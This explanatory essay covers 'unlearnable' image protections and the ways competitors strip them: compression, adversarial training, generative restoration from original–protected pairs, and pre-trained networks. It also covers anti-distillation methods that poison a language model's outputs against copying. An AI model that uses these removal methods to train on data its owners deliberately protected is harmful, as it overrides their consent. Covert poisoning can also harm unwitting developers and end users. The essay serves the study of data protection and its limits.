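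When the training data mixes clean and protected images, high accuracy doesn't prove that the protection failed, because the clean images alone may be enough to train a good model. It is more useful to compare a model trained on the clean images alone with one trained on both. Huang, Ma and colleagues made this comparison for error-minimising noise, and Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) made it for a newer method of their own in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*. Both studies used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18.

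| Protection | Share of images protected | Clean images alone | Clean and protected images | All images, none protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 94.95% |
| Error-minimising noise | 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 94.95% |
| Newer method | 60% | 87.84% | 89.89% | 93.86% |
| Newer method | 80% | 77.36% | 85.70% | 93.86% |

Both papers describe the accuracy with and without the protected images as similar, but in the last row the protected images added 8.3 points. Unprotected images would have added 16.5, so the competitor still got about half the benefit of copying. In the second row, it got about a quarter. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) uses the same comparison and reports that a competitor gains less from images protected by its method than from those protected by most earlier methods.

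Protection works better when the owner has all the images of something. When Huang, Ma and colleagues altered only the bird images in CIFAR-10, the trained network misclassified almost every new bird picture in the strongest case, while the other classes were largely unaffected. A company with the only good photographs of a rare machine part could therefore stop a competitor's model from recognising that part, but the method would not work for something as widely photographed as cats.

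They also protected the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset of 10,575 people. The system recognised those 50 in new photographs only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs of these people showed the same person, because it had learned how to compare faces from the photographs of the other 10,525.

### Ways to remove the protection

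A competitor can process the images before training, change the training itself, or use a generative model to restore the original images. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), processing takes little compute but is unreliable, while generative restoration is effective but harder to use on a large scale.

The simplest kind of processing is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people barely notice, including much of the protective noise. Adversarial training takes more computation. Before each training step, the competitor makes small changes to the images that raise the model's loss as much as possible, then trains on the altered images. A model that relies on faint patterns does badly on these images, so it has to learn features that small changes don't easily disrupt.

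Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested both countermeasures on CIFAR-10. In the compression column, they also turned the images grey.

| Protection | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Strong compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 89.57% | 82.40% |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.53% | 89.31% | 82.12% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 18.91% | 34.45% | 80.04% |
| One altered pixel per image | 27.24% | 20.10% | 72.14% |
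| A different blur for each class | 21.89% | 48.58% | 21.94% |
| Imperfect restoration (their method) | 10.39% | 32.21% | 29.42% |

Both countermeasures also lower accuracy on unprotected images, as the first row shows. After allowing for that loss, they undid error-minimising noise almost completely. The single-pixel alteration withstood adversarial training, but accuracy rose to 85.27% when the researchers pasted patches of some training images into others. A competitor with a clean test set can try several countermeasures and keep the one that works best.

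The rival can also automate the search for image operations that weaken the protection. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, first train a surrogate model on the protected images until it depends on the noise. They then look for combinations of up to 18 standard image operations, such as blurring and shearing, that raise the surrogate's loss, since these probably disrupt the model's reliance on the noise. Training on images altered this way brought accuracy back up to 80.0% on data protected with error-minimising noise. Choosing the operations at random gave 77.29%, so the search added little here, and random choice did better against two other kinds of protection.

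The most complete restoration requires some images in both original and protected form. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BridgePure*, point out that if the protection is a public tool, anyone can make such pairs by running their own unprotected images through it. They trained a generative model on the pairs to reverse the changes, then used it to clean images whose originals they didn't have. With 500 pairs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under error-minimising noise rose from 23.79% to 93.64%, compared with 94.01% for unprotected data. With 4,000 pairs, accuracy reached at least 92.9% for all nine kinds of protection in the main test.

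A company can keep its protection tool private, but a competitor may still obtain pairs of original and altered photographs. If users post the same photographs on two websites and only one site alters them, the competitor can match the copies. The competitor can also find pairs if the company republishes, in altered form, photographs that it first published without protection.

Competitors that start with a pre-trained network may not need to clean the images, because such a network can use real features from the start. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained first on ImageNet reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise, compared with 16.42% for one trained from scratch. Another kind of protection lowered the pre-trained network's accuracy only from 84.10% to 82.72%.

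### A false sense of security?

Lu and colleagues mention the criticism that unlearnable data provide "a false sense of security", which comes from *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2022). That paper argues that the owner has to choose the changes before publishing and can't alter copies that others have already saved. The competitor can keep the images for years and try each new countermeasure or kind of model until one works.

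Designers have responded to each countermeasure with stronger protection. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) counters adversarial training with noise that keeps the loss low even after the competitor's changes. In the table above, the noise held accuracy under adversarial training to 34.45% instead of 89.31%, but compression still raised accuracy to 80.04%.

Li and colleagues designed noise for pre-trained networks by looking for a pattern strong enough that adding the "dog" pattern to a picture of a cat makes a pre-trained network call it a dog. The network then relies on the pattern even when it already recognises the animal. The noise lowered a pre-trained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. It still worked after moderate compression, but at the strongest compression setting accuracy rose to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for unprotected images compressed as heavily.

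Huang, Styborski and colleagues blur all the images of a class with the same random filter, then partly reverse the blur with a second filter, which is the "restoration" in the paper's title. The restored images look sharper but keep a fine pattern specific to their class. This method kept a competitor's highest accuracy lower than the other methods they tested did, at 43.24%. The competitor reached that figure with self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from images without their labels. The five countermeasures they tested didn't include a generative model trained to remove the poison, so the results don't show that the method would withstand something like BridgePure.

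These replies can protect new images, but not images that a competitor has already saved. Unlearnable data are therefore better at delaying a competitor than at shutting it out permanently. A delay may be enough if the data lose value quickly, as data on current prices or this season's products do.

### Making a model's answers less useful to copy

A company that sells access to a model also publishes data, namely the model's answers. In distillation, a competitor sends the model (the teacher) many questions and trains its own model (the student) on the answers. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. A developer who wants to prevent this has the same problem as the social network, because the answers must remain useful to customers.

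*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy and colleagues, 2019) describes an early defence for classifiers that alters the probabilities a service returns. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing a cat, 25% a lynx and 5% a dog. A rival's model trained on these numbers can learn that cats resemble lynxes more than dogs. The service can swap the last two numbers and still give "cat" as the best answer. This doesn't affect customers who want only the best answer, but it gives worse information to those who use the probabilities to decide which photographs a person should check.

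Language models return text, so the developer has to alter the words. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this while the model writes. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. In its simplest form, the method multiplies the probability of each token by

exp(λ × h)

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here h estimates how much a student would be harmed by training on that token, and λ sets the strength of the protection. If the model would choose "so" with a probability of 60% and "hence" with 40%, and λ × h is 0 for "so" and 1 for "hence", the probability of "hence" rises to 64%. The reader gets an equally good sentence, and many such choices together can make the text worse for training.

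The developer estimates h with a small surrogate student and a copy of it with slightly worse parameters. A token is harmful if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the surrogate does, because training on it would move a student towards the worse parameters. A larger λ harms students more, but it also makes the teacher generate words that would normally be unlikely, so customers get worse answers too.

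A rival could respond much as it would to altered images. It could use another model to rewrite the answers, or keep only solutions whose code runs or whose arithmetic is correct. It could also train on answers from several companies' models, so that no single developer controls all its data.

When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it took the simpler step of hiding the model's full reasoning from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning leaves rivals less to copy and plants no errors in what users still see, but honest users lose a way to check how the model reached its answer.

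### An attack or a lock?

Unlearnable data affect only people who train on them. The owner doesn't break into anyone's system, and a competitor can avoid the damage by leaving the data alone. But the changes are designed to escape notice, so someone with permission to use the data could train on them without knowing that they are poisoned.

*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) proposes a way to warn such users. In its example, a company publishes protected video frames for research on self-driving cars, along with a hidden watermark. Approved laboratories receive a secret key, which is a list of numbers. They multiply each pixel value by the matching number and add up the results, and a high total indicates that the image is poisoned. The company also gives them a program that removes the poison, so that it hinders only unapproved users. But if a laboratory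 leaked a few hundred cleaned frames, competitors could pair them with the published versions and train a restoration model.

People who never copied anything can suffer too. A developer who has unknowingly trained on protected images of one class among many could easily miss the small drop in overall accuracy and release the model. The model might then return a few bad search results in a shopping app, or fail to recognise another vehicle when used in a car.

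The people in the photographs may gain little from the lock, because the social network keeps the originals and can still train on them. The lock preserves the network's advantage over competitors without giving users any more control. Huang, Ma and colleagues instead had in mind people who alter their own pictures before uploading them, so that the social network never receives a clean copy.
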